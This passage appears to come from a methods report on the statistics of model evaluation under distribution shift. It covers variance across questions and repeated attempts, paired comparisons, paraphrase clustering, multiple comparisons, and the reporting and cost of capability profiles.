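where D is the variance in pass rate between questions and V is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question. More attempts shrink only V/k. For reinforcement learning's 35% at level 4 of the Spectrum, with eight attempts at each problem, the interval is about 12 points either way if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, but only 4 points if every problem has the same 35% chance.

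Comparing two systems item by item on the same items is usually more precise than comparing their averages. Suppose A solves 22 of 64 problems and B solves 14, a lead of 12.5 points. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the lead runs from −3 to 28 points, so B could be the better system. But if both solved 12 of the same problems, A alone solved 10 and B alone solved 2, and the interval for the paired differences runs from 2 to 23 points. In Wang's example, a coding test with 164 questions, two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison with one answer per question to separate them. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

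Variants of one item aren't independent. If a test has 64 problems with four wordings each, treating them as 256 separate items gives a confidence interval of about ±6 points. If a model that solves one wording nearly always solves the other three, the correct interval is close to ±12 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites cases where the correct standard error is more than three times the reported one.

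A profile also contains several estimates, so at least one is more likely to be wrong by chance. With five independent 95% intervals, the probability that at least one misses the true value is about 23%. Two noisy curves can cross by chance, so to establish a ranking reversal, an evaluator should show that A is reliably ahead at one distance and reliably behind at another. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues compare whole curves, using a paired Wilcoxon test to check whether one model tends to be ahead across the thresholds. However, their thresholds reuse the same molecules, so the results are not independent and the test's p-values may be too small. None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs, which evaluators can measure only by repeating the training.

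### What to report, and what it costs

A reader who wants to apply a profile to a different use needs the following:

- the source, the shift direction and the measure of distance, and whether the evaluator fixed the measure before seeing the results
- the score, the interval and the number of items at every distance, including any items removed because nobody could answer them
- the scores of an untrained model, of guessing and, if possible, of a system trained on the target
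- the size of the training set, the recall of training data, the number of training runs and any known overlap with pretraining
- how the evaluator chose the version of the model to test
- the range, weights or error limit behind any single-number summary, and the use they came from

Most of this takes little work to report once the tests have been run, but running them can take a long time if every distance needs a newly trained model. A SPECTRA curve took between an hour and five days, depending on the model, and making the splits took from five minutes to nine hours. For the slowest model, each round of training took about two hours, so five settings with three splits each would take a little over a day, but the curve would be coarser. Ektefaie and colleagues point out that researchers need to make the splits only once for each task and can then publish them for others.

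If the model needs no retraining, the main expense is often labelled test data. Five distances with 385 items each require about 1,900 labels. An evaluator with fewer labels can start with a few widely spaced distances and add more where the score changes most, but this can miss a dip between two distances where the model scores equally well.
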